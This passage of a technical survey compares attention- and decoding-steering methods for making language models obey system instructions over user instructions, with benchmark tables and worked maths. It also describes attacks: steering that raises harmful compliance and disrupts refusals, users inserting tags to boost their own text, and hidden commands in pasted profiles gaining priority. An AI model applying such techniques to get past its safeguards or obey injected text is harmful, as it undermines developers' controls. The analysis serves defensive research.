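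Kim and colleagues guard against this by using the contrast to rerank only the model's ten most likely tokens. On a benchmark of system prompts that describe preferred behaviour, this raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score from 3.25 to 3.68 out of 5. The score peaked at a strength of 2 and dropped slightly at 3. Kim and colleagues reached 3.95 by adding a small trained network that scores how well each candidate token fits the system prompt, but the network takes the model's hidden states as input and needs about 65,000 training examples.

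The second run roughly doubles the computation. Kim and colleagues measured an increase from 24.4 to 49.1 milliseconds per token for the contrast alone. Peak memory rose only from 2.9 to 3.0 GB, though the increase would be larger with longer prompts because each run needs its own key-value cache.

### Applying the contrast only when roles conflict

Contrastive decoding with a fixed strength changes every token, even when the user has asked for nothing improper. Liu and colleagues instead apply the contrast only when a lower-ranked message has too much influence. For each new token, their program hides each role's messages in turn and measures how much the output probabilities change. If hiding the user's messages changes them more than hiding the system message does, the program treats this as a violation of the hierarchy. It then subtracts the log-probabilities computed without the system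 message from those computed without the user's messages, and adds the rescaled difference to the logits. This adjustment weakens as the reply gets longer.

| Model | Conflict, unsteered | Conflict, steered | No conflict, unsteered | No conflict, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.2 | 51.4 | 66.0 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.2 | 41.5 | 73.1 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.8 | 42.8 | 85.2 | 80.4 |

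These are *IHEval* formatting scores, averaged over single-turn and multi-turn conversations. When instructions conflict, steering improves scores much more than prompting does on Llama, but only modestly more on the two Qwen3 models. Adding the hierarchy prompt to steering raised Qwen3-4B's score further, to 45.1, but reduced Llama's from 51.4 to 38.9.

The trigger does not prevent all side effects. On *IHEval*'s safety tasks, the method raised Llama's score under attack from 29.2 to 53.8 but lowered its score on harmless versions with the same division into roles from 62.3 to 54.3. A user's message can legitimately have more influence than the system's, such as when it contains the text to work on, so influence is an imperfect sign of a violation. Each step needs three to five variants of the prompt, but the program runs them as one batch, so latency is only about twice the normal level,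 according to Liu and colleagues.

### Contrasting a prompt with one span hidden

Tian and Zhang (2024), in *Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation*, use the same arithmetic to strengthen a chosen span. Their second run keeps the prompt but replaces the span's embeddings with those of a filler token, such as the one used for padding. All other tokens keep their positions. If $z$ are the normal logits and $z^{\text{mask}}$ the logits with the span hidden, the method samples from

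$$\text{softmax}\left(z^{\text{mask}} + \omega\,(z - z^{\text{mask}})\right)$$

At $\omega=0$ the span has no influence, and at $\omega=1$ the model behaves normally. Tian and Zhang assume that the logits change along a straight line between these two points and extend the line beyond 1. Substituting $\omega = 1+\alpha$ gives Dong and colleagues' formula, with the masked prompt in place of the default prompt. In the language example, a developer could mark only "answer in English" and leave the rest of the system message at its normal strength.

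Tian and Zhang designed the method for programming after finding that code models pay less attention to the user's request as their output gets longer. Their largest gain was on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python tasks, where DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B rose from 75.6% to 88.5% of tasks solved. But this version applied the method only after the first attempt had failed the benchmark's tests, so the model effectively got a second try and could not fail a task it had already solved. With the method always on, the score was 83.2%, and the average gain across six models was 4.7 points.

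The best strengths $\omega$ were low, between 1.05 and 1.60, and varied by model. When Tian and Zhang tuned the strength on one model and used it on others, the average gain on HumanEval disappeared.

The method did much less well in an independent comparison. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, applied it to five Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models. One task, CounterFact, gives an old fact and a new fact that contradicts it, and the model should answer from the new one. Another, Bias in Bios, states a person's occupation and follows it with a long biography that may point elsewhere. The table compares anchoring with simply putting double asterisks around the important text:

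| Model | Task | Plain | Asterisks | Anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | CounterFact | 39.0 | 56.2 | 69.3 |
| Gemma3-12B | CounterFact | 45.3 | 48.7 | 93.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Bias in Bios | 76.1 | 80.6 | 37.0 |
| Gemma3-12B | Bias in Bios | 91.3 | 92.9 | 46.9 |

Anchoring beat asterisks on CounterFact, but it made all five models worse on Bias in Bios, where asterisks helped them all. A badly chosen anchoring strength may explain some of the decline. Still, these results make it risky to use anchoring on a new task without testing it there. Neither paper tested anchoring on conflicts between system and user messages, so it is unknown whether it helps system messages take precedence.

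Anchoring can also be slow. Tian and Zhang report an average running time 1.27 times the normal one, but the average includes tasks on which the method never ran. With prompts of about 4,400 tokens, Li and colleagues measured 5.87 seconds per example, up from 0.55, partly because the implementation could not process several examples at once.

### The access each option needs

| Option | Required access | Cost while running |
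|---|---|---|
| Emphasis, reminders, asterisks | The prompt text | A few extra tokens |
| Contrast between two system prompts | Next-token probabilities for both prompts, and control over which token comes next | About twice the computation |
| Contrast triggered by role conflicts | The same, plus runs with individual roles hidden | About twice the latency |
| Selective Prompt Anchoring | The same as for two prompts, plus a way to mask the span | A second run for each token |

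Only the first option works with a service that returns nothing but finished text. The others usually require an open-weight model on the developer's own hardware, where the developer could edit the internals too. The choice then depends more on accuracy, speed and side effects than on access.

The published evidence favours editing on accuracy, but the margin is not well measured. V-Steer scored 70.8 on the *IHEval* formatting conflicts with Llama-3.1-8B, against 51.4 for Liu and colleagues' contrastive method, and V-Steer barely slows generation. But the two teams' unsteered scores differ by about five points, and Zeng and colleagues did not test contrastive decoding as a baseline.

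## Raising attention to marked text: PASTA, SpotLight and InstABoost

If a head draws mostly on "answer in French", attention steering is the most direct way to make it draw more on "answer in English". *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduced PASTA (Post-hoc Attention Steering Approach), which lowers the weight of everything outside the marked span in selected heads. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025; published at EACL 2026) introduced SpotLight, which aims to give the span a set share of attention in every head. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025; revised March 2026) proposed InstABoost (Instruction Attention Boosting), which raises attention to the span by one fixed amount in every head.

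### One operation at three strengths

A head turns the raw score $s_t$ of each token into a weight proportional to $e^{s_t}$. Adding a constant $B$ to the score gives

$$e^{s_t + B} = e^B \cdot e^{s_t}$$

so adding $B$ before the softmax multiplies the token's unnormalized weight by $e^B$. If the marked span had a share $c$ of the head's attention and the multiplier is $M = e^B$, its share after the softmax is

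$$c' = \frac{Mc}{Mc + 1 - c}$$

All three methods fit this formula. They differ in how they set $M$ and in which heads they change:

| Method | Scores it changes | Amount it adds | Heads | Multiplier $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASTA | All unmarked tokens | $\ln \beta$, with $\beta = 0.01$ | A selected subset | $1/\beta = 100$ |
| SpotLight | Marked tokens, if their share $c$ is below a target $\tau$ | $\ln(\tau/c)$ | All | $\tau/c$ |
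| InstABoost | Marked tokens | A constant $B$ | All | $e^B$ |

PASTA raises attention to marked text by lowering the weights on unmarked text, which works because only relative sizes matter in the softmax. Dividing every unmarked weight by 100 has the same effect as multiplying every marked one by 100. Zhang and colleagues chose to divide because it is numerically more stable.

They also considered adding a constant to the marked tokens' attention weights after the softmax, but rejected it. Their objection does not apply to InstABoost, which has the effect of adding a constant to the raw scores before the softmax. Suppose two marked tokens have weights of 0.04 and 0.01. Adding 0.5 to each weight gives 0.54 and 0.51 before rescaling, which makes them nearly equal. Adding a constant to the raw scores multiplies both weights by the same factor, so the first token keeps four times the weight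 of the second.

### A worked example

Suppose a head gives the system instruction 0.05 of its attention, the user instruction 0.25, and everything else in the prompt 0.70. The three rules change these shares as follows:

| | System instruction | User instruction | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| InstABoost, $M = 5$ | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| SpotLight, $\tau = 0.2$ | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
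| PASTA, $\beta = 0.01$ | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

InstABoost raises the system instruction's weight to $5 \times 0.05 = 0.25$. The weights now total 1.20, so the instruction's share is $0.25/1.20 \approx 0.21$. PASTA instead shrinks the unmarked weights to 0.0025 and 0.007. The total is then 0.0595, so the instruction's share is $0.05/0.0595 \approx 0.84$.

SpotLight misses its target of 0.2 here. It multiplies the system instruction's weight by $0.2/0.05 = 4$, which raises it to 0.20, but the total weight also rises to 1.15, so the final share is only 0.17. Reaching 0.2 exactly would take a multiplier of 4.75. The shortfall comes from the rule itself, which Guardieiro and colleagues quote correctly from Venkateswaran and Contractor. Venkateswaran and Contractor prove that whenever SpotLight changes the weights, the new share lies between $\tau/(1+\tau)$ and $\tau$, or between 0.167 and 0.2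 in this case. The target is therefore a ceiling on the steered share, although Guardieiro and colleagues describe it as a minimum.

The user instruction and everything else shrink by the same factor in every row. None of the three rules distinguishes the rival instruction from the question the user wants answered, so a boost strong enough to suppress the instruction also reduces attention to the question. Zeng and colleagues describe a variant that marks both instructions, raising attention to the system instruction and lowering attention to the user instruction. Multiplying the first by 5 and the second by 0.25 gives shares of about 0.25 for the system instruction, 0.06 for the user instruction and 0.69 for everything else, which keeps nearly all of its weight.

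The rules also treat heads differently depending on how much attention the system instruction had to begin with:

| System share before | InstABoost, $M = 5$ | SpotLight, $\tau = 0.2$ | PASTA, if it selects the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.167 | 0.091 |
| 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

InstABoost barely changes a head that gives almost no attention to the instruction. SpotLight changes that head most, multiplying the instruction's weight by 200, and doesn't change the third head. SpotLight's increase restores attention that the instruction has lost to long text, but it interferes with a head that does an unrelated job, such as tracking grammar.

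### PASTA's results on four tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested PASTA mainly on LLaMA-7B and GPT-J, two base models that had no training as chat assistants. The prompts have no system or user roles. Two of the four tasks mark an instruction, and two mark a piece of information:

- In JSON formatting, the prompt contains a short biography, and the marked instruction asks for the person's occupation as JSON.
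- In pronoun changing, the marked instruction asks the model to replace "she" and "he" with "they".
- In Bias in Bios, the marked text is the sentence that states the occupation.
- In CounterFact, it is the new fact.

PASTA first needs a search for useful attention heads, using 1,000 labelled examples from each task. The last two columns below show LLaMA-7B's results when this search excluded the task being tested and when it included it.

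| Measure | Plain prompt | Prompt with three examples | PASTA, task left out | PASTA, task included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid JSON | 60.0% | 84.9% | 88.2% | 96.6% |
| Correct occupation in the JSON | 54.9% | 73.6% | 49.1% | 85.1% |
| Pronouns changed | 71.8% | 59.1% | 83.7% | 96.4% |
| Bias in Bios | 87.4% | 88.8% | 93.5% | 95.3% |
| CounterFact | 58.5% | 87.5% | 98.8% | 99.6% |

The fourth column applies to a developer who has a new rule and no labelled examples. In that column, the model wrote valid JSON more often than with a plain prompt but gave the correct occupation less often. The gap between format and accuracy was wider for GPT-J, even with the task included in the search. Its rate of valid JSON rose from 28.8% to 91.5%, while correct occupations fell from 25.1% to 18.6%. The model followed the marked format instruction but made less use of the biography, which was unmarked.

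The pronoun scores need some caution because the original metric could reward empty responses. Li and colleagues changed it when they reused these tasks for a later method. One of PASTA's results looks suspicious for a related reason. With the task left out of the search, PASTA raised GPT-J's pronoun score from 39.9% to 91.6% but lowered its fluency score from 5.91 to 3.00. The fluency score measures the variety of word sequences, so it drops when text is repetitive, and Zhang and colleagues discarded any result below 3.0.

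PASTA made the wording of an instruction matter less. Zhang and colleagues wrote three versions of the JSON and pronoun instructions and averaged the scores over both models. The averages ranged from 39.3% to 67.1% with plain prompts and from 76.0% to 86.9% with PASTA.

Vicuna-7B is a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions, so its results better indicate how PASTA would perform in a chat product. The model changed pronouns correctly 95.7% of the time without PASTA and 98.8% with it. PASTA raised the rate of valid JSON only from 65.4% to 66.1% when it used heads that had worked across all four tasks on LLaMA-7B, but to 90.5% when it used heads chosen for JSON alone. PASTA can therefore help an instruction-tuned model, but the gain may depend on searching for heads suited to the specific instruction.

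### SpotLight's results on seven models

Venkateswaran and Contractor used newer instruction-tuned models, from Qwen2.5-3B to Qwen2.5-72B, and kept the target at 0.1 for all of them. They compared SpotLight with PASTA on 75 heads per model. IFEval contains one to three checkable instructions per prompt, and ManyIFEval contains ten. HotpotQA asks questions whose answers require combining two facts from a set of ten paragraphs. These are averages over the seven models, calculated from their results:

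| Measure | Unsteered | PASTA | SpotLight |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, all instructions followed | 43% | 44% | 51% |
| ManyIFEval, all ten instructions followed | 17% | 18% | 23% |
| HotpotQA, exact answer | 50% | 52% | 55% |

SpotLight improved every model on both instruction benchmarks. Venkateswaran and Contractor report an average gain of 26% across the two, relative to the unsteered score, which is about seven percentage points. The HotpotQA gain is harder to apply in practice because they marked the two supporting facts, which the benchmark identifies in advance. A real system that knew which two facts mattered could leave out the other paragraphs.

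They also built five-turn conversations that state the instructions once, at the start. Over the five turns, accuracy fell by an average of 18.2% without steering and 9.3% with SpotLight. This matters for system messages, which also come first and have to apply to everything after them. Repeating the instructions at every turn is a strong alternative. In a separate comparison, it reduced the unsteered model's decline from about 20% to about 5%, and adding SpotLight improved accuracy further.

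Their refusal tests come closest to a conflict between system and user. The system prompt lists forbidden topics and tells the model to reply "I cannot answer" to any question about them. The user then asks such a question, often in disguise. Refusals of any kind rose by an average of 6.2% on the WildJailbreak benchmark and 4% on CoCoNot. These increases are weak evidence that the models followed the system prompt more closely, because safety training already teaches models to refuse many of the same questions. Use of the exact phrase is better evidence, since the phrase comes from the system prompt. It rose by an average of 9.7% on WildJailbreak and 10% on CoCoNot, and by 28.3% and 22% on Llama-3.1-8B.

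SpotLight had little average effect on harmless questions. It improved results by 2% on the first benchmark and worsened them by 2% on the second. PASTA made Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B refuse every harmless question in WildJailbreak, so its refusal scores on those models are meaningless.

Venkateswaran and Contractor also compare SpotLight with a version that rescales the attention weights after the softmax to match the target. This version did worse, especially at high targets, which they attribute to abrupt changes in the distribution of attention. That explanation is doubtful because multiplying the weights and renormalizing is equivalent to adding a constant to the scores, as SpotLight does. Zeng and colleagues also point out this equivalence. The second version may simply have done worse because it is a stronger intervention, since it reaches the target while SpotLight falls short.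 At a target of 0.5, a head that starts near zero ends at about 0.33 under SpotLight and 0.5 under exact matching.

### GUIDE and InstABoost

Silva, de Domenico and colleagues (2024) introduced InstABoost's rule earlier, under the name GUIDE, in *Pay Attention to What Matters*. GUIDE adds the same constant, $B$, to the attention logits of all marked tokens. They asked Mistral-7B to summarise texts in French and marked that instruction. With $B = 2$, a multiplier of about 7.4, the share of summaries in French rose from 29.4% to 60.4%. Writing the instruction in capitals or putting "Important:" before it made no notable difference. On the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the share rose from 43.4% to 59.8% at $B = 2$ but fell to 0.2% at $B = 5$, a multiplier of about 148.

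That collapse helps reconcile the PASTA and InstABoost results. Zhang and colleagues found that steering every head with PASTA was worse than not steering at all, whereas Guardieiro and colleagues steer every head with InstABoost and report gains. PASTA's multiplier is 100, while InstABoost's never exceeds 20. The results may differ mostly because of this gap in strength, although the two teams also used different models.

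On the French task, Silva and colleagues found that the raw attention the instruction received predicted compliance little better than guessing (AUC 0.58). A measure that tracks the instruction's contribution through all the layers reached 0.74. This measure allows for a token's existing hidden state typically being about 100 times larger than the update from one attention layer. Attention shares are therefore not a direct measure of obedience, and those in the worked example describe what each rule does to one head but do not predict the reply.

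Guardieiro and colleagues evaluated InstABoost on 15 tasks with Llama-3-8B. Six ask the model to express an emotion while it answers a question, and four ask it to answer as if it sought power or wealth. Two ask it to comply with harmful requests. The last three ask for a non-toxic completion, a truthful choice between two answers, and a correct answer to a trivia question. In each case the instruction comes directly before the user's text. The table gives the success rate for each type of task, with the truthfulness and trivia tasks combined:

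| Task type | No instruction | Instruction only | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 4.3% | 69.3% | 82.3% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Power or wealth seeking | 16.0% | 86.0% | 88.5% | 79.0% | 92.5% |
| Harmful compliance | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 59.4% |
| Questions and truthfulness | 59.0% | 62.5% | 56.0% | 58.0% | 62.5% |
| Toxicity reduction | 5.0% | 64.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |

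PASTA and SpotLight both score below the plain instruction on questions and toxicity, and SpotLight also does so on power and wealth seeking. Guardieiro and colleagues conclude that these two methods are unreliable and that InstABoost never harms performance, but the table shows InstABoost two points below the plain instruction on toxicity. The 95% intervals overlap for all of these declines. All three methods clearly improve performance on emotion tasks, and InstABoost produces a clear jump in harmful compliance.

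The tuning also favoured InstABoost. Guardieiro and colleagues chose its multiplier for each task on separate validation examples, from a range that started at 1, which means no steering. With that option available, InstABoost should rarely do much worse than the plain instruction. On both question tasks its scores are identical to the plain instruction's, which is what a multiplier of 1 would produce. By contrast, PASTA ran at a fixed strength of 100, and SpotLight's lowest target was 0.1.

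The score for harmful compliance is the least convincing. Neither of the two sample replies that Guardieiro and colleagues print for InstABoost helps with the request. Asked for a tutorial on breaking into a bank's database, the model wrote that it was "a malicious actor" who wanted to do so, and stopped. The safety classifier that scored the replies may have counted such statements as harmful. Adding a random vector to the hidden states scored 82.5% on the same tasks, more than any method designed for the purpose. The score therefore seems to respond to anything that disrupts the model's refusals, and a high score does not necessarily mean that the model followed the instruction.

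Results on a second model, Gemma-7B, were mixed. InstABoost raised open-ended wealth seeking from 38% to 84%. On the matching power-seeking task, however, it scored 34%, below both the plain instruction (36%) and PASTA (58%).

### A theory of competing rules

Guardieiro and colleagues also offer an account of why boosting works and when it should fail. They adapt Logicbreaks, an earlier mathematical model of how a transformer applies rules. In this model, the system keeps a list of facts, each with the value 1 (true) or 0 (false). Every rule has the form "if these facts are true, make that one true". Instruction rules come from the marked span. Competing rules come from everything else, including the user's text and the system's own earlier steps. Each step works as follows:

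1. Attention gives the same score to every rule whose conditions hold, and a much lower score to all others.
2. The system adds the conclusions of the applicable rules to the current facts. Each conclusion counts in proportion to its rule's attention weight, times a fixed scale $\mu$.
3. A fact becomes true if its value is at least 2/3 and false if it is at most 1/3.

Suppose $m$ instruction rules and $k$ competing rules apply. With a multiplier $M$, each competing rule gets a weight of $1/(mM + k)$, and each instruction rule gets $M$ times as much. A hostile rule that tries to erase a true fact has to pull its value from 1 down to 1/3. If the rule has strength $\kappa$, it therefore needs

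$$\kappa \cdot \frac{\mu}{mM + k} \ge \frac{2}{3}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \kappa \ge \frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{mM + k}{\mu}$$

apart from a small error term. Take invented values of $m = 2$, $k = 8$ and $\mu = 12$. Without boosting, a strength of 0.56 is enough to erase the fact. With $M = 5$ the hostile rule needs a strength of 1.0, which is 1.8 times as much. The same bound holds for a rule that tries to make a false fact true. Guardieiro and colleagues prove a related but different bound for one that tries to cancel an instruction rule.

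Boosting also weakens competing rules that the answer needs, such as those that carry the details of the user's question. A normal rule has a strength of 1 and must raise a false fact from 0 to at least 2/3. In the example, it contributes 1.2 without boosting, exactly 2/3 at $M = 5$, and 0.43 at $M = 10$, which is too little for the model to pick up the user's detail. The theory thus predicts that more boosting helps up to a point, after which the model follows the instruction and ignores the question.

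Another prediction is that the protection weakens in long prompts. If $k$ is 98 instead of 8, a multiplier of 5 forces a hostile rule to be only 1.08 times as strong. The system's own earlier steps count towards $k$, so the protection also weakens as a reply gets longer. SpotLight might work better in these cases, because its multiplier grows as the instruction's share of attention shrinks. Guardieiro and colleagues did not test the prediction, since their tasks are single short prompts.

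The theorems depend on strong assumptions. Every applicable rule must start with the same score, and the added constant must be smaller than the gap between applicable and inapplicable rules. The instruction must also reduce to simple if–then rules, which is easier for "answer in English" than for "be tactful". The first assumption fails in the worked example because the user instruction starts with five times as much attention as the system instruction, so a multiplier of 5 only makes their attention equal.

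Guardieiro and colleagues use the same theory to argue that SpotLight suppresses useful context. Their proof assumes that the instruction's share of attention ends up at or above the target. Whenever SpotLight intervenes, its formula leaves that share at or below the target, so the proof does not cover the cases it is meant to explain. SpotLight may still suppress useful context, since replies generated with it became less relevant at high targets in their experiments.

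To check the theory, they trained a small transformer on synthetic logic problems and attacked it with text that triggers specific failures. Repeating the attack text strengthens the attack, and as $B$ increased, it took more repetitions to erase facts or suppress rules. Attacks meant to force false conclusions did not work reliably even without boosting, so for these they could show only that boosting kept the model's outputs sensitive to the rest of the input for longer. Accuracy on problems without an attack fell only from 99.6% to 99.3% as $B$ rose from 0 to 2.5. These results support the theory in a setting built to resemble its assumptions, but they are weak evidence about chat models reading ordinary prose.

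### Obedience without a rival instruction

Most of the tasks behind these numbers contain one instruction and no conflicting one. "Summarise in French" competes with the English of the source text, and "express sadness" competes with the model's usual tone. A model that ignored roles entirely could get full marks on both, so these tasks test whether a model follows an instruction, not whether it gives the right instruction precedence. CounterFact does contain a contradiction, but it is between two facts, and the words "previously" and "currently" already show which to use. The best evidence on precedence in the three papers is SpotLight's increase in exact refusals, but it covers only one kind of rule, which safety training also supports.

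Steering that makes a model follow system instructions more often may not help when those instructions conflict with the user's. In any one head, the system instruction overtakes the user instruction only if the multiplier exceeds the ratio of the user instruction's original share of attention to the system instruction's. Venkateswaran and Contractor used a target of 0.1 throughout, which in the worked example would raise the system instruction from 0.05 to 0.10 of the head's attention and leave the user instruction with 0.24. Zeng and colleagues likewise argue that InstABoost does not by itself guarantee the right order of authority.

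Their own experiments show that attention steering can resolve conflicts between system and user instructions when it acts on both. They raised attention to the system's constraint and lowered attention to the user's on the contradictory prompts from *Control Illusion*, where the unsteered models obeyed the system less than 18% of the time. Primary-constraint accuracy reached 58–79%, depending on the model and prompts. The experiments don't show how much each change contributed, so a developer who marks only the system message may not get the same result.

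These methods raise attention to marked text regardless of who wrote it. In the harmful-compliance tasks, for example, Guardieiro and colleagues used InstABoost to strengthen an instruction to give harmful answers. Venkateswaran and Contractor leave the effect of marking hostile text to future work. A developer could also mark hostile text by accident, by pasting a customer's profile into the system message and marking the whole message. A command hidden in the profile would then get the same boost as the product's rules.

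GUIDE's interface adds another risk because it finds the important text by looking for special tags in the prompt. In a product that worked this way, a user could type the tags around "answer in French" and the program would boost it. The application should instead identify the important text from its own record of who wrote each message.

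## Editing stored keys and values instead of attention weights

The methods in the previous section change attention scores or weights, but fast attention software never holds those weights in an editable form. SEKA (Spectral Editing Key Amplification) and V-Steer avoid this problem by changing the vectors that attention works on. SEKA edits the keys of marked tokens so that queries match them more strongly. V-Steer edits stored values so that an attention head draws more from the system instruction and less from the user's, while its attention weights stay the same.

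### The cost of editing attention directly

For a prompt of $T$ tokens, each head has a $T \times T$ table of attention weights, or about 19 million numbers at 4,362 tokens. Qwen3-8B has 32 query heads per layer, so one layer's tables take about 1.2 GB at two bytes per number, or 12 GB for a batch of ten prompts. Optimized GPU programs (kernels) such as FlashAttention never build these tables. They read the keys and values in blocks, keep running totals for the softmax and the weighted values, and discard each block's weights. This saves time as well as memory, because moving numbers in and out of GPU memory is slower than the arithmetic.

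The published versions of PASTA and SpotLight need the weights, so they fall back on a slower path that computes and stores them. The table shows the measured overheads:

| Method | Model | Unsteered time | Steered time | Ratio | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASTA | Qwen3-8B | 0.55 s per prompt | 1.58 s | 2.9 | 23.1 GB |
| SEKA | Qwen3-8B | 0.55 s per prompt | 0.58 s | 1.05 | 0.03 GB |
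| AdaSEKA | Qwen3-8B | 0.55 s per prompt | 0.82 s | 1.5 | 15.6 GB |
| SpotLight | Llama-3.1-8B | 2.99–3.70 s per reply | 3.41–4.91 s | 1.14–1.33 | No figure |
| Attention steering | Llama-3.1-8B | 10.3 ms per token | 24.7 ms | 2.40 | About 0.1 GB |
| V-Steer | Llama-3.1-8B | 10.3 ms per token | 10.4 ms | 1.01 | About 0.05 GB |

The first three rows come from Li and colleagues, who used prompts averaging 4,362 tokens and measured memory in batches of ten. SEKA added little overhead even though they edited 175 of the model's 288 sets of keys. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *PRISM-Δ*, where SEKA increased the time from 1.180 to 1.194 seconds on the same model. AdaSEKA, the adaptive version of SEKA, needs far more memory than SEKA.

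The last two rows come from Zeng and colleagues, who ran both methods on *IHEval* tasks. Their attention steering used little extra memory, probably because their prompts were shorter and the table of attention weights grows with the square of the prompt's length.

On Granite 3.1 8B, an IBM model, SpotLight took 1.03 to 1.29 times as long as the unsteered model, and it appears to add less overhead than other attention steering methods. These figures may understate the slowdown, because Venkateswaran and Contractor ran both the steered and unsteered models without batching or other optimizations, so their baseline may already have been slow. They acknowledge that SpotLight uses more memory and rules out some caching optimizations.

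PASTA also takes longer to set up than SEKA. In Li and colleagues' tests, PASTA's search for useful heads took about two hours per model, while SEKA's took one to two minutes.

Zeng and colleagues argue that attention steering must build the full table by construction. That is too strong for a fixed boost such as InstABoost's. A program could append a 1 to every query, append $B\sqrt{d}$ to the key of every marked token, and append 0 to all other keys. The scores would then be

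$$\frac{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{k}_t + B\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{d}} = s_t + B$$

for marked tokens, and a fast kernel could in principle process the longer vectors without ever exposing the weights. SpotLight is harder to fix this way because it must know an instruction's current share of attention before it can choose the boost. The figures above therefore describe existing implementations rather than a permanent limit.

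### How SEKA finds directions in key space

Li and colleagues presented SEKA at the ICLR conference in 2026. They had noticed that, in some heads, a word's key shifts in a consistent direction when the prompt asks about that word. SEKA learns such directions in advance:

1. GPT-4o writes short contexts with questions and answers. One context is "The portfolio manager allocates capital across equities and bonds", and the answer to its question is "capital".
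2. The model reads each context alone, then after the matching question, then after an unrelated one. For every set of keys, the program collects the answer's keys in three matrices, $H$ (context alone), $H^+$ (matching question) and $H^-$ (unrelated question), with one row per token.
3. The program computes $\Omega^+ = H^\top H^+/n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. This matrix records how strongly each coordinate of the neutral keys varies with each coordinate of the relevant ones. $\Omega^-$ does the same for the irrelevant keys.
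4. A singular value decomposition splits $\Omega^+$ into perpendicular directions ranked by strength. The program keeps the strongest as the columns of a matrix $U^+$ and forms the projection $P^+ = U^+U^{+\top}$, which extracts the part of a key that lies along those directions. It forms $P^-$ in the same way from the weakest directions of $\Omega^-$.

At inference, the program replaces the key of each marked token with

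$$\mathbf{k}' = \mathbf{k} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(g^+P^+\mathbf{k} + g^-P^-\mathbf{k}\right)$$

where the gains $g^+$ and $g^-$ set the strength. It does so only in heads whose keys differ enough between the matching and unrelated questions. Because the edit comes before the attention computation, a fast kernel can use the new keys like any others. In practice $P^-$ does little. Its best gain was zero in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and task that Li and colleagues tuned.

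With one projection and a gain of $g$, the edit multiplies the part of the key along the chosen directions by $1+g$ and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if the key is $(1, 2)$, the chosen direction is the first coordinate, and $g = 1$, the edited key is $(2, 2)$. For a query of $(1, 0.5)$, the dot product rises from 2 to 3, so the token gets more attention. For a query of $(-1, 0.5)$, it falls from 0 to −1, so the token gets less. InstABoost adds the same amount for every query, but SEKA's boost depends on the query and can be negative. This might explain why SEKA's best gain for one task on Gemma3-12B was −0.5.

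AdaSEKA tries to reduce the tuning by choosing directions for each prompt. It stores separate directions, called experts, from four datasets and mixes them according to the query $\mathbf{q}$ of the prompt's last token. Expert $m$ gets the weight

$$a_m = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{5} (\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{u}_m^{(k)})\,\sigma_m^{(k)}}{\max_{j}\left|\sum_{k=1}^{5} (\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{u}_j^{(k)})\,\sigma_j^{(k)}\right|}$$

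where $\mathbf{u}_m^{(k)}$ are the expert's five strongest directions and $\sigma_m^{(k)}$ their strengths. The edited key is $\mathbf{k} + g\sum_m a_m P_m\mathbf{k}$.

A weakness of this formula is that an expert's weight can depend on an arbitrary choice in the software. A singular value decomposition determines each direction only up to its sign, so $\mathbf{u}$ and $-\mathbf{u}$ are equally valid. Both give the same projection $P_m$ but different values of $a_m$.

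### What SEKA improves

Li and colleagues used three of the tasks from PASTA's evaluation. For PASTA, the table gives the best of three ways of choosing heads:

| Model | Task | Plain | PASTA | SEKA | AdaSEKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | CounterFact | 39.0 | 92.7 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Bias in Bios | 76.1 | 86.3 | 88.7 | 88.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Pronouns | 98.0 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 99.7 |
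| Gemma3-4B | CounterFact | 55.0 | 78.4 | 98.0 | 98.7 |
| Gemma3-4B | Bias in Bios | 89.9 | 82.6 | 92.4 | 92.9 |
| Gemma3-4B | Pronouns | 41.3 | 67.4 | 81.5 | 93.8 |
| Gemma3-12B | CounterFact | 45.3 | 68.3 | 98.9 | 92.5 |
| Gemma3-12B | Bias in Bios | 91.3 | 94.7 | 93.0 | 91.1 |
| Gemma3-12B | Pronouns | 93.9 | 68.5 | 97.7 | 96.9 |

SEKA improved on the plain prompt in every row, unlike PASTA. But Li and colleagues tuned SEKA separately for each model and task, using 500 validation examples for CounterFact and Bias in Bios, and the best positive gains ranged from 0.16 to 2.42. A developer with a new rule and no examples would have to guess the settings. AdaSEKA has fewer settings, but two of its experts came from the training sets of CounterFact and Bias in Bios, so its results on those benchmarks don't show how well it handles unfamiliar tasks.

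The learned directions matter less on some models than others. With random directions in the same heads, Qwen3-8B still scored 96.1 on CounterFact and 87.3 on Bias in Bios, so most of its gain came from strengthening keys in suitable heads, in almost any direction. Gemma3-12B scored only 63.1 on CounterFact with random directions.

Ge and colleagues suggest that relevant and irrelevant text share some of SEKA's strongest directions. Their method decomposes the difference $\Omega^+ - \Omega^-$, which cancels any shared direction. It also gives weak heads a smaller boost instead of excluding them. Accuracy on Bias in Bios with Qwen3-4B rose from 90.9% to 92.4%, and the text lost about half as much fluency as with SEKA. The method took 1.26 times as long as running the model without steering.

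Li and colleagues also tested SEKA on prompts with 30 passages, only one of which contained the answer. Models tend to miss answers in the middle of such prompts. Marking the middle passages reversed the pattern, but marking all 30 helped mostly at the ends and could make the weakness in the middle slightly worse.

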